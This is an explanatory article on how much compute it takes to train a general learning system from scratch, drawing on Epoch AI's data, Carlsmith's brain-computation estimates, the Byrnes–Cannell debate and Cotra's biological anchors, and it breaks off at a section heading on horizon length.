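# How much compute it takes to train a general learning system from scratch, and what the estimates mean for compute thresholds

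## What training compute is, and what it means to train from random initialisation

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while adjusting an AI model to its task. It is the closest thing the field has to a common measure of the size of a training effort. Researchers estimate how much of it is needed to train a general learning system, meaning one that can learn a very wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones, with one learning method. Several governments attach legal duties to any model whose training compute exceeds a set amount.

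The unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. A training run might take a total of 10^21 FLOP (a one followed by 21 zeros). A chip's speed is measured in FLOP/s, or operations per second. People often confuse the two units, partly because many writers spell both "FLOPs". Training totals span an enormous range, so researchers compare them in orders of magnitude, each a factor of ten.

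### Training, running and starting from nothing

A neural network, the kind of program behind nearly all current AI, is in effect a very long formula full of adjustable numbers called parameters. In a language model, the formula takes in text, cut into word fragments called tokens, and gives a probability for every token that might come next. Training repeats one step many times. The computer runs some text through the formula, compares the predictions with the tokens that actually came next, works out which small change to each parameter would reduce the error, and makes all those changes at once. Running the finished model needs only the first part of that step, and the parameters stay fixed. This takes compute every time someone uses the model, but none of it counts as training compute.

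With random initialisation, the computer sets the model's parameters to random values before the first training step. A language model in this state produces gibberish, and anything it can do later comes from training.

Even when a model is trained from random initialisation, engineers choose the shape of its formula, the rule for adjusting it and the data, usually after many smaller trial runs. The usual training compute figures leave those trials out. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a large public database of AI models, uses "training compute" for the final run alone. On that definition, it concluded in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 took less training compute than the older GPT-4.5, but it thought GPT-5 likely took more compute to develop when experiments were included.

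### Building on compute that someone has already spent

Most people who train a model today do not start from random parameters. The alternative that takes the least compute is fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model a little further for a particular purpose. OpenAI made InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, by fine-tuning GPT-3 to follow instructions. Epoch AI lists 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP for InstructGPT and 3.1 × 10^23 for GPT-3, so nearly all of InstructGPT's figure is compute used to train GPT-3. But Epoch's database doesn't always include the original model's compute. It lists UnifiedQA, a question-answering system that the Allen Institute for AI fine-tuned from Google's T5, at 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP, about a two-thousandth of its figure for the largest T5. Including or leaving out the original model's compute can therefore change a fine-tuned model's figure by three orders of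 magnitude.

Continued training is the same idea on a larger scale. The developer resumes general training, often on a large new body of text. Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority built its 70-billion-parameter ALLaM model this way, training Meta's Llama 2 further on Arabic and English text. The database lists 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP for ALLaM and 8.1 × 10^23 for the underlying Llama 2 model, so Meta's training accounts for roughly three quarters of ALLaM's total.

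Distillation is a less obvious case, because no parameters need to be copied. The developer trains a new model, the student, to imitate the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. An essay from Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, a Google language model called BERT, using 3% of the compute used to train BERT. That 3% covers only the student's training, so a developer who doesn't already have BERT would have to train it first and would use 103% in total.

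So a student can start with random parameters and still not learn from scratch, since the teacher's outputs pass on much of what the teacher learned. This makes it harder to say whether current models are trained from scratch. According to the same essay, developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic training text, and synthetic text typically comes from earlier models. In the strict sense, training from random initialisation means that nothing carries over from an earlier trained model, whether as parameters or as data. The strict sense is the relevant one for estimating how much compute general learning takes when there is no earlier model to copy.

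### Two ways to work out the total

If the size of the model and the amount of training text are public, a rule of thumb gives the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is roughly the number of operations each parameter requires per token. When a token passes through the model, the computer multiplies a number by each parameter and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations. Working backwards from the error takes about four more, two to pass the error signal to the previous layer and two to find how the parameter should change. The rule leaves out the operations that compare tokens with one another, which are a small share of the work unless the passages of text are very long. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, so the rule gives 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, which matches Epoch's figure to within rounding.

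The other method ignores the model and looks at the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful arithmetic. It is well below one because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, assumes 40% for a well-run job and mentions that Google claimed about 46% for its PaLM model. He puts the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 chip at about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, halving the number of bits roughly doubles the speed, so the H100's peak is about 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers.

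By the first formula, training a small model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of text takes 6 × 10^9 × (2 × 10^10) = 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. An outsider who knows neither number might know only that eight H100s worked on the job in 16-bit arithmetic for 10 hours and 25 minutes, or 37,500 seconds. At 40% utilisation, that gives 8 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 37,500 = 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. The figures in this example were chosen so that the two estimates match exactly. In practice the outsider has to guess the utilisation, and any error in that guess changes the estimate by the same proportion.

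The first formula assumes a *dense* model, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a small part of the network. For these, the formula should use the number of active parameters. Open Athena (2026), in *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched*, announced an open training run with 535 billion parameters in total, 23 billion of them active, and 18 trillion tokens. The active count gives about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Using the total would give 5.8 × 10^25 FLOP and lead to the wrong conclusion that the run used more compute than GPT-4.

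Reinforcement learning causes a different problem. The model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Producing the attempts takes much of the compute, so counting only the tokens the model finally learns from leaves out a good part of the total. This omission used to matter little, but Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (May 2025) includes a guess that the reinforcement learning behind OpenAI's o3 used about as much compute as the main training of GPT-4. The hardware formula still works in this case if someone discloses the hardware.

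Often a model's training compute isn't known, so Epoch AI estimates it from test scores. It fits a curve relating scores to training compute for models where both are known, then reads off the compute for the model in question. When Epoch tried this method on models with known totals, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and by 4.6 for DeepSeek-V2. Two Epoch pages also give different figures for GPT-4.5, 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP and 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP. Errors of this size are small on a scale that spans more than twenty orders of magnitude, but they can put a model on the wrong side of a legal threshold.

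### A ladder of known training runs

The totals below come from Epoch AI. The last column converts them into H100-months. One H100-month is the work one H100 does in a month of 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, or about 10^21 FLOP.

| Model | Developer and year | Training compute (FLOP) | H100-months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (image recognition) | University of Toronto, 2012 | 4.7 × 10^17 | 20 minutes |
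| GPT-2 | OpenAI, 2019 | 1.9 × 10^21 | 2 |
| AlphaStar (plays *StarCraft II*) | DeepMind, 2019 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 100 |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI, 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 300 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek, 2024 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 3,200 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI, 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 20,000 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI, 2025 | 2.1 × 10^26 | 200,000 |
| Grok 3 | xAI, 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 330,000 |
| Grok 4 | xAI, 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 480,000 |

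AlphaStar took nearly sixty times as much compute to train as GPT-2, but it could only play one video game. Training compute measures the amount of computation used in training. How general the resulting model is depends on what the developer trained it to do and how well the method works.

Epoch AI names Grok 4 as the largest known run, and estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Grok 4 dates from July 2025, and developers have since trained much stronger models without publishing totals. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calling GPT-6 Astra the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs (graphics processors, the type of chip that does most AI training). The chips were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which reach about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic.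 If the run lasted ninety days at 40% utilisation, the hardware formula gives roughly 8 × 10^26 FLOP. The ninety days are a guess, and 8-bit arithmetic could double the result. It seems safe to put the largest runs of late 2026 near 10^27 FLOP, and they may well be higher.

### What a rung costs

We can use hardware prices to convert these totals into dollars. IntuitionLabs, drawing on third-party price guides, gives $25,000 to $31,000 for a single H100 in August 2026, in line with the $26,000 per chip that Epoch AI uses for 2025. IntuitionLabs gives $250,000 to $320,000 for a server with eight H100s. An owner who writes the server off over four years pays about $650 to $830 per chip per month, before electricity, buildings and staff. Four years is a reasonable lifetime because Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading chip and the last frontier model trained on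 it. Renting costs more, at about $1,460 per chip per month if we use the $2 an hour that Clark assumed in 2024.

Matching GPT-2's raw compute, two chip-months, therefore costs between $1,200 and $2,600, which a hobbyist could pay. GPT-4's 20,000 chip-months would cost between $13 million and $17 million on owned servers, or about $29 million at Clark's rental rate. Clark would add 50% for bugs and failed attempts. His own figure for 10^25 FLOP is only $6.9 million, because he assumes 8-bit arithmetic, which gives twice as many operations per hour.

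Training time has fallen along with price. OpenAI took 90 to 100 days to train GPT-4. According to *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025), by December 2025 a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could do 23 runs of that size in a month, or about one every 31 hours.

All these figures describe systems that engineers have built, so they don't establish how much compute a general learner would need if it started from random parameters. Human brains show that general learning is possible, since a child learns language, arithmetic and the rules of football with the same organ. But estimates of the compute required that start from this fact range from about 10^21 FLOP to about 10^41. One H100 could perform the low figure in a month. The roughly 20 million AI chips that the largest designers had shipped by late 2025 would need some 400 billion years to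 perform the high one, if each chip were equivalent to an H100. The amounts of compute that trigger legal duties, such as the European Union's 10^25 FLOP, lie between these two estimates, which leaves open whether a training run that produced a general learner would fall above such a threshold or far below it.

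## How much computation the human brain performs

Every estimate of training compute that starts from the human brain needs a figure for how fast the brain computes, in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). This figure describes running a brain rather than training one. Researchers can't measure it directly, because neurons exchange electrical and chemical signals instead of doing floating-point arithmetic, so they estimate how many FLOP/s a computer would need to do the same work.

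The most detailed answer is Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts and wrote the report for a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. He looks for a computing speed that would be enough, given the right software, for any cognitive task a human brain can do, though the minimum could be much lower. He compares the problem to planning a brick bridge with only one existing bridge to study. Counting its bricks shows how many are enough, but a better design might need fewer.

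Carlsmith's summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (published under the organisation's former name, Open Philanthropy), makes clear that the figure has to cover the brain's learning as well as its moment-to-moment activity, because learning a new skill is one of the tasks. The compute used to run a language model normally doesn't include any learning.

### Counting spikes through synapses

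Carlsmith gives most weight to an estimate built up from the brain's parts. Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike travels along a branching fibre to junctions called synapses, where it raises or lowers the voltage of the next neuron. If that neuron's voltage gets high enough, it fires a spike of its own. Some synapses have a larger effect than others, and the size of the effect (the synapse's weight) changes with experience. Synapses therefore play roughly the part that parameters play in an artificial network. The estimate multiplies three numbers:

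FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per synapse per second × FLOP per spike

The brain has about 10^11 neurons. Most estimates give each of them 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, which makes 10^14 to 10^15 in total.

Firing rates are harder to estimate. Recordings from living animals mostly show between 0.01 and 10 spikes per second, but electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. On one estimate, more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex are nearly silent. Carlsmith relies more on energy limits, because spikes use a lot of energy. Lennie calculated in 2003 that the energy supply allows neurons in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, about 0.16 spikes per second on average. Assuming that spikes use little energy raises this only to 0.94, and an average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Carlsmith uses a range of 0.1 to 1. Several older estimates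 of the brain's computation assumed 10, 100 or even 200, which is one reason they were higher.

The third number is the arithmetic per spike. In the simplest model, a spike adds the synapse's weight to the next neuron's voltage, and that is one FLOP. Real synapses are messier. They release their chemicals partly at random, and the effect of a spike rises and fades over some milliseconds. One published estimate budgets 40 FLOP for this time course alone, so Carlsmith uses 100 as a high figure. The two ends of the range are then:

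- low: 10^14 × 0.1 × 1 = 10^13 FLOP/s
- high: 10^15 × 1 × 100 = 10^17 FLOP/s

A computer would also have to work out, many times a second, whether each neuron fires. The simplest rule from artificial networks, applied every 10 milliseconds, takes about 100 FLOP/s per neuron. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the currents in a neuron, takes about a million. Multiplying by 10^11 neurons gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s again. This agreement is limited evidence for the range, because Carlsmith started from one FLOP per spike and then checked which models would be covered by allowing 10 to 100 times more.

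Researchers have no agreed model of how brains learn. Three of the experts favoured estimates in which learning roughly doubles the compute needed to run the network, and the range is wide enough to include that. The brain also signals in other ways, such as with chemicals that diffuse through the tissue, but these are mostly slower or less precise than spikes, so Carlsmith expects them to add little to the total.

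### How far off the count could be

The range would be much too low if single neurons do more than add up their inputs. In 2020 Beniaguev and colleagues trained an artificial network to predict the output of a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron. The network needed seven layers, and Carlsmith estimates that running it takes about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s, which would be 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons. When the researchers removed the effects of one type of receptor from the simulated neuron, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

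Carlsmith treats this result as suggestive. The researchers thought a smaller network might be enough. Even if predicting a neuron takes a large network, the neuron can't necessarily do everything the network can, just as a hurricane can't be used as a supercomputer even though predicting it takes one.

The method also counts computation at a synapse only when a spike arrives. Some brain simulations update every synapse every millisecond, and counting that way gives at least 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s.

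There are also reasons to lower the estimate. An engineer who did not understand Nvidia's V100 chip and used the same method would greatly overestimate its speed. The chip has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks 10^9 times a second, so counting one FLOP per transistor per tick gives 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Its actual speed is about 10^14 FLOP/s, so the estimate is 200,000 times too high. Neurons also seem to duplicate one another's work. About ten variables may be enough to describe most of the activity in a local network of thousands of neurons. Overall, Carlsmith finds the case for smaller figures stronger than the case for larger ones.

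### Checks from programs, energy and communication

Another approach is to find a program that does the same job as part of the brain, then scale up its computation to the whole brain. The retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye, suits this approach because neuroscientists understand it unusually well. The roboticist Hans Moravec assumed that it detects edges and motion, which took about 100 calculations per detection in his robots. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina. At ten detections per fibre per second, the retina would perform 10^6 × 100 × 10 = 10^9 calculations per second. The whole brain is between a thousand and a million times the size of the retina, depending on whether one compares neurons, mass, energy use or synapses. Moravec's figure therefore implies 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second for the brain.

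But the retina does more than Moravec assumed, such as anticipating motion and adapting to changes in light. Neural networks that predict its spikes would need roughly 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for a whole retina, which scales up to 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the brain. Carlsmith counts this as weak evidence for a higher figure, because nobody has shown that the networks need to be so large.

Carlsmith makes a similar comparison with the visual cortex. The image classifier EfficientNet-B2 labels photographs about as accurately as people do on a standard test, using 10^9 FLOP per image. People recognise about ten images a second, so matching their speed takes 10^10 FLOP/s. Carlsmith then guesses how much of the visual cortex this task occupies, and how much more compute fully human recognition would take than the classifier uses. His middle guesses are 1% of the visual cortex, which is 0.01% to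 0.1% of the brain's neurons, and 100 times the compute. These give 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain, and his other guesses widen the range to between 10^13 and 3 × 10^17. He calls the inputs "very made-up". The first guess may not have a right answer, since the visual cortex does much besides labelling pictures and has no separate part reserved for it.

The brain's energy use suggests a rough ceiling on how much computation it performs. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules of heat at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, enough for some 7 × 10^21 erasures a second. An ideal computer using that much power could reach 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s if each operation erased one bit, or about 10^21 if each erased eight. With multiplier circuits like those in current chips, the limit is nearer 10^19. These limits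 apply to ordinary computer arithmetic, and in theory a machine can do long computations while erasing very few bits. Even so, several experts thought the compute needed to match the brain was far below the ceiling, and Carlsmith thinks it is unlikely to be above it.

The last method estimates the brain's computation from how quickly it moves information, on the reasoning that a well-designed machine has computation and communication in proportion. Paul Christiano, an adviser on the project, loosely estimated that the brain communicates no better than a V100, which suggests 10^14 FLOP/s or less. AI Impacts, a research group, compared the brain with eight supercomputers on communication speed and got 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Open Philanthropy's summary includes both estimates but says that Carlsmith has not checked them.

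| Method | Estimate for the whole brain (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|
| Spikes through synapses | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Retina, edge and motion detection only | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Retina, networks that predict its spikes | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Visual cortex | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Energy limit | at most 10^19 to 7 × 10^21 |
| Communication | 10^14 or less, or 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, and he puts the chance that the brain's tasks require more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10%. His median for the kind of model used in the spike count is also around 10^15 FLOP/s. These are personal judgements, and he stresses that experts do not agree. A single H100 has a 16-bit peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s.

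### Byrnes's lower figure

Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, argues that even 10^14 FLOP/s is a very conservative upper bound on the compute needed to run an artificial general intelligence (AGI). By AGI, he means a system that can do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. His estimate applies a few years after people first learn to build such a system, when they have had time to make it efficient.

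He starts from Carlsmith's spike count and lowers each number in it:

- **Synapses.** He takes 10^14 and rejects 10^15. He traces the larger number to an unexplained figure in a talk, and to a calculation that overlooked how few of the brain's neurons are the large pyramidal cells of the cortex, which have thousands of synapses each.
- **Firing rate.** He thinks 0.1 spikes per second is a better guess than 1. The neurons that fire fastest are small, so they count for little in an average over synapses.
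- **Arithmetic per spike.** He is comfortable with one FLOP. In one published model that he finds plausible, what a pyramidal cell does with its inputs amounts to a few ANDs and ORs, which would cost even less.

These choices give 10^14 × 0.1 × 1 = 10^13 FLOP/s, and Byrnes allows for up to 10^14.

Byrnes then argues that the whole method overcounts, because it measures the computation needed to simulate the brain's hardware. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly in a few clock cycles. It can also get the answer by simulating the chip from a pocket calculator, keeping track of thousands of transistors and wires, but this is slower by orders of magnitude. In Byrnes's view, a computer that adds up spikes is doing something like simulating the calculator, and a programmer who understood the brain's learning algorithm could write it directly for the computer's own chip. He divides the estimate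 by perhaps 100 to account for this, which would bring it down to between 10^11 and 10^12 FLOP/s, though he admits that he offers no justification for the number.

In December 2025 Byrnes added an example from video games. The 1990 Super Nintendo ran at about 3 megahertz. One programmer needed a 3-gigahertz PC processor, a thousand times faster, to emulate it perfectly. Less faithful emulators had run the same games well enough on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s.

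So exact simulation can easily use a thousand times more compute than necessary. But these examples involve machines that people designed and understood, and nobody yet knows the brain's algorithm well enough to implement it directly. Some of the brain's work may also be harder for a chip than for a cell. Rosa Cao, one of the experts Carlsmith consulted, pointed out that protein interactions require no extra resources from a cell but take a lot of compute to simulate. Another of those experts, David Dalrymple (known as davidad), argued for 1,000 FLOP per synapse per second in a reply to Byrnes. That comes to 10^17 FLOP/s for 10^14 synapses, the top of Carlsmith's range.

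Byrnes gave a 75% chance that a gaming PC with one Nvidia RTX 4090, which performs about 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s, could run his von Neumann-level system at human speed. The median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was then 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s for a human-level system five years after its first demonstration. Byrnes suspects that part of the gap comes from Metaculus's less demanding definition of "human-level". He thinks a very large language model might meet that definition by using a lot of compute, while a von Neumann-level system would need new ideas.

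### What newer synapse counts change

Recent neuroscience suggests that 10^14 is a somewhat low estimate of the number of synapses in the human brain. *Synaptic transmission in supragranular layers of the human cortex*, a December 2025 review, reports estimates from computer models of about 20,000 to 30,000 excitatory synapses per pyramidal neuron in the upper layers of the human cortex. That is roughly three times the figure for a rodent.

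*Spatially targeted inhibitory rhythms differentially affect neuronal integration*, from March 2026, gives a reason why many earlier synapse counts may have been low. Researchers often count spines, the small bumps on a neuron's branches where excitatory synapses usually sit, but they miss the ones that point towards or away from the microscope. The true number of synapses may therefore be about three times higher. The paper uses a density from electron microscopy, which gives its model neuron about 26,000 excitatory synapses. This density was chosen partly because the model neuron needed it to fire at a reasonable rate.

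The human cortex has 12 to 16 billion neurons, according to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* (2024). If each had 20,000 to 30,000 synapses, the cortex would have between 2.4 × 10^14 and 4.8 × 10^14 synapses. This is probably an overestimate, because many cortical neurons are smaller than pyramidal cells. But *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* (2024) assumes 6.6 × 10^8 synapses per cubic millimetre. At that density, the cortex's grey matter, which fills about half a litre, would have 3.3 × 10^14 synapses, which is within the range above. Most of the brain's other neurons are tiny cells in the cerebellum with few synapses each, so they shouldn't change the total much.

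A better guess for the synapse count is therefore around 3 × 10^14, which is three times Byrnes's number and still in the lower half of Carlsmith's range. This estimate is still rough. *On human nanoscale synaptome* (2024) warns that neuron counts vary widely between people, brain regions and counting methods.

Each spike uses energy at every synapse it reaches, so a neuron with more synapses can fire less often with the same energy. If energy is the real constraint, the number of spikes through synapses per second may hardly change, so the brain doesn't necessarily compute three times as much. A factor of three is also small beside the uncertainty about how much arithmetic each spike requires. Carlsmith's figures for this differ by a factor of 100, and Beniaguev's result would widen the range much further.

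### How much a brain remembers

Carlsmith's figures assume that the computer has all the memory it needs and can move data to the processor quickly enough. Byrnes tries to estimate how much memory that is. Counting synapses would suggest about 60 terabytes, assuming 10^14 synapses that each store 4.7 bits. One study that Carlsmith cites found that a synapse can store at least that much.

Byrnes estimates that the cortex stores about 10 gigabytes, starting from the size of GPT-3. The model's parameters take up 700 gigabytes at 32 bits each, and he guesses that compression could reduce this to 100 with little loss. He also guesses that GPT-3 contains about 100 times as much knowledge as any person has about things like vocabulary, celebrity gossip and insects. A person's knowledge of this kind would then fit in about 1 gigabyte, and since it occupies perhaps a tenth of the cortex, the whole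 cortex would hold about 10. As a check, he notes that a person would have to permanently store 100 bits every second for 25 years to accumulate 10 gigabytes, which seems to him rather a lot.

This is about a thousandth of a bit per synapse. Byrnes offers some reasons why the brain might store so little in each one. An artificial vision network can learn one edge detector and apply it everywhere in an image, while each small patch of the visual cortex probably has to learn its own. More generally, synapses do calculations as well as storing information. If one fact is used in a thousand calculations, the brain may need a thousand synapses for it.

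A commenter objected that the argument is circular, because it depends on a language model from 2022 already storing everything that human-level language requires. Another reader, Gunnar Zarncke, brought up people with extraordinary memories. Kim Peek, an American savant, reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes estimated that that much English text, efficiently compressed, would take only about 3 gigabytes. But Peek also memorised phone books, which are harder to compress, and nobody knows in what form he stored any of it. In June 2024 Byrnes raised his upper estimate to 100 gigabytes.

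He also conceded that he had confused the useful information a brain has stored with its capacity to store information. A language model with 10^11 random parameters that has trained on a single token has enormous capacity but has learned almost nothing. The spare capacity still matters for learning. Byrnes suggests that a learner uses it to keep faint track of a huge number of hypotheses, nearly all of them false, in case evidence builds up for one of them. Once it has learned which ones to believe, it can discard the rest. This would explain why developers often get better results by training a large model and distilling it into a small one than by training the small one directly. It also means that a brain-like system could need far more memory while it learns than it needs to store what it finally knows. Byrnes expects the faint hypotheses to matter little in everyday running, because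 he thinks fewer than 1% of spikes through synapses have to do with updating them.

### Cannell's objections about sparse wiring and bandwidth

Jacob Cannell, who has written at length about brains and AI hardware, accepts Byrnes's figure of about 10^14 spikes through synapses per second. But he argues in the comments under Byrnes's essay that a graphics chip couldn't process them at anywhere near its advertised speed.

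One problem is that the brain is sparse. Each neuron connects to only a small fraction of its neighbours, and most neurons are silent at any moment. A graphics chip, however, reaches its peak speed when it multiplies dense grids of numbers, in which nearly every entry matters. Cannell estimates that a dense grid large enough to hold the brain's connections would have 10^15 entries, nearly all zeros. Updating it 100 times a second would take 10^17 FLOP/s, a thousand times the number of spikes per second.

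Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data from its memory, is the other problem. When a chip runs a single copy of a network, it fetches each weight from memory and uses it only once. At about one byte per operation, 10^14 operations a second require 10^14 bytes a second. The RTX 4090 can fetch 10^12 bytes a second, so matching one brain would take about 100 of them.

Another commenter, an engineer who works on AI chips, found a similar limit in memory size. He estimated that 17 H100s could in theory do the brain's arithmetic. But storing one byte for each of 68 trillion synapses takes 68 terabytes, which he estimated would require about 960 chips and cost about $24 million.

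Byrnes replies that a machine doesn't have to store the synapses. If a person's knowledge fits in 10 gigabytes, a 4090 can read all of it 100 times a second, or ten times a second at his revised figure of 100 gigabytes. The revised figure would not fit in the 4090's 24 gigabytes of memory. He also doubts that thinking requires reading everything. People often fail to notice that a picture resembles an old drawing until someone reminds them of it, which suggests that they use only a small part of what they know at any moment.

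Cannell thinks this misses a trade-off between storage and computation. A computer has to work through much of a compact store of information to answer any question, while a larger store with more structure, such as a well-indexed database, needs less work per question. He thinks the brain uses extra synapses to save computation, and that compressing its contents to 10 gigabytes would increase the computation it needs.

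Byrnes tests this by comparing the brain with GPT-3. He estimates that one forward and backward pass through GPT-3 takes about 3 × 10^11 FLOP. If the cortex performs 10^14 FLOP/s, the language areas make up a tenth of it, and a thought takes 0.3 seconds, then those areas use 3 × 10^12 FLOP per thought. That would be ten times GPT-3's figure, whereas Cannell's theory implies that the brain should use much less than GPT-3. Cannell's own estimates are about 8 × 10^11 FLOP for GPT-3 and between 3 × 10^11 and 3 × 10^12 for the brain, which he regards as about equal. The comparison treats one pass through GPT-3 as equivalent to one human thought, so it is weak evidence either way.

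Much of the disagreement is about what kind of program would run. Cannell's figures are persuasive for a system that copies the brain's wiring connection by connection. Byrnes expects programmers to find a form of the algorithm that suits the chip, and he points out that existing models handle language, speech and motor control with between a hundredth and a hundred-thousandth of 68 terabytes. Bandwidth is less of a problem for a data centre that runs many identical copies, because a chip can fetch a weight once and use it for all of them. That saving would shrink if each copy kept learning and its weights diverged from the others'.

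Representing sparse connections as a dense grid filled out with zeros increases the number of FLOP, because the chips also process the zeros. A shortage of bandwidth keeps the count at 10^14 FLOP/s but leaves the chips idle much of the time. A hundred 4090s running one brain with this bottleneck would have a utilisation of about 1%, compared with 40% for a well-run training job.

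## Turning brain figures into training estimates: the biological anchors

To estimate training compute from the brain's speed, one has to decide what counts as the brain's training. It could be a single childhood, or the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that produced a brain able to learn from a childhood. Ajeya Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, worked out six answers, which she called biological anchors, and gave each a probability. She wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, which also produced Carlsmith's study of the brain.

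Transformative AI (TAI) is AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra pictures a model that would raise the world economy's growth rate from 3% a year to roughly 30%. Her estimates are for training such a model with 2020 methods, after a few years of work on the details. She treats later improvements in method separately, which matters when comparing her figures with 2026 models.

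### One lifetime of brain activity

The lifetime anchor is the simplest. Cotra takes 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain, in line with Carlsmith's central estimate, and assumes that a person needs about a billion seconds (32 years) to reach peak productivity:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

That is only about ten times the compute DeepMind used to train AlphaStar. Cotra didn't expect the methods of 2020 to learn as efficiently as a child, so she multiplied by an inefficiency factor of 1,000:

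10^24 FLOP × 1,000 = 10^27 FLOP

Her main reason was that AI models were already using far more experience than a person gets. Reading GPT-3's training text at human speed would take about 100 of these 32-year lifetimes, and AlphaStar played *StarCraft II* for the equivalent of 10,000. She also drew on a rough comparison by Paul Christiano, who found that human-made devices tend to cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture as their natural counterparts. Babies may also be born with some useful knowledge, such as a sense of what faces look like, which a network would have to learn. Cotra calls the choice of 1,000 somewhat arbitrary, and other researchers dispute it.

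The factor is the median of a very wide distribution. Cotra gives a 50% chance that 1,000 lifetimes' worth of compute would be enough, and the distribution has a long tail of much larger amounts.

She then lowers the probability of the smallest estimates. AlphaStar's training cost about $1 million, and companies would have paid far more for a transformative model. If so little compute were enough, she reasons, someone would probably have trained one already. She therefore sets the probability of anything below 10^23 FLOP to about zero and applies a discount between 10^23 and 10^27 FLOP that shrinks as the figure rises. This removes about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and raises its median to 10^28 FLOP.

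### A neural network the size of a brain

Cotra puts most of her weight on three anchors that take only the brain's speed from biology. They assume that a transformative model would be an ordinary neural network, somewhat larger than a brain, and that its need for data would follow the trends of 2020. The formula is:

training compute = F × H × K × P^α

F is the compute the model uses per *subjective second*, the time the model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. For a language model, that much data is three or four words. Cotra sets F at 10^16 FLOP, ten times her figure for the brain, to allow for engineers' designs being less efficient than nature's.

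P is the number of parameters. Typical networks perform between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time they run, and Cotra thinks that between one run every ten seconds and ten runs a second would match human speed. She settles on about 30 FLOP per parameter per subjective second, which gives 3 × 10^14 parameters, close to the number of synapses in the brain.

The last part, K × P^α, is the number of data points the model must learn from. In a worked example, Cotra uses K = 1,700 and α = 0.8. With that exponent, a model with ten times as many parameters needs 6.3 times as many data points. Each data point also takes ten times as much compute to process, so total training compute rises about 63-fold. For 3 × 10^14 parameters, the formula gives 6.5 × 10^14 data points, or about two per parameter.

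H is the horizon length, the amount of experience the model goes through to get one learning signal. Epoch AI describes it as roughly the amount of data needed to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. A model that predicts the next word gets a signal after every word, so its horizon is about a second. If a model spends two subjective years writing a novel and gets feedback on its quality only at the end, its horizon is two years.

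Cotra considers everything from one second to 32 years plausible, and divides this range into three parts, each spanning a factor of 1,000. The middle part has a median of 8.8 hours, or about 3.2 × 10^4 seconds. With the central value for each input, the medium-horizon estimate is:

10^16 × (3.2 × 10^4) × (6.5 × 10^14) ≈ 2 × 10^35 FLOP

Her published median is 3 × 10^34. She calculated it from probability distributions for all the inputs, so it doesn't have to equal the product of their central values. Moving to the short or long horizon changes only H, by a factor of 1,000.

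### Why the horizon might be long or short

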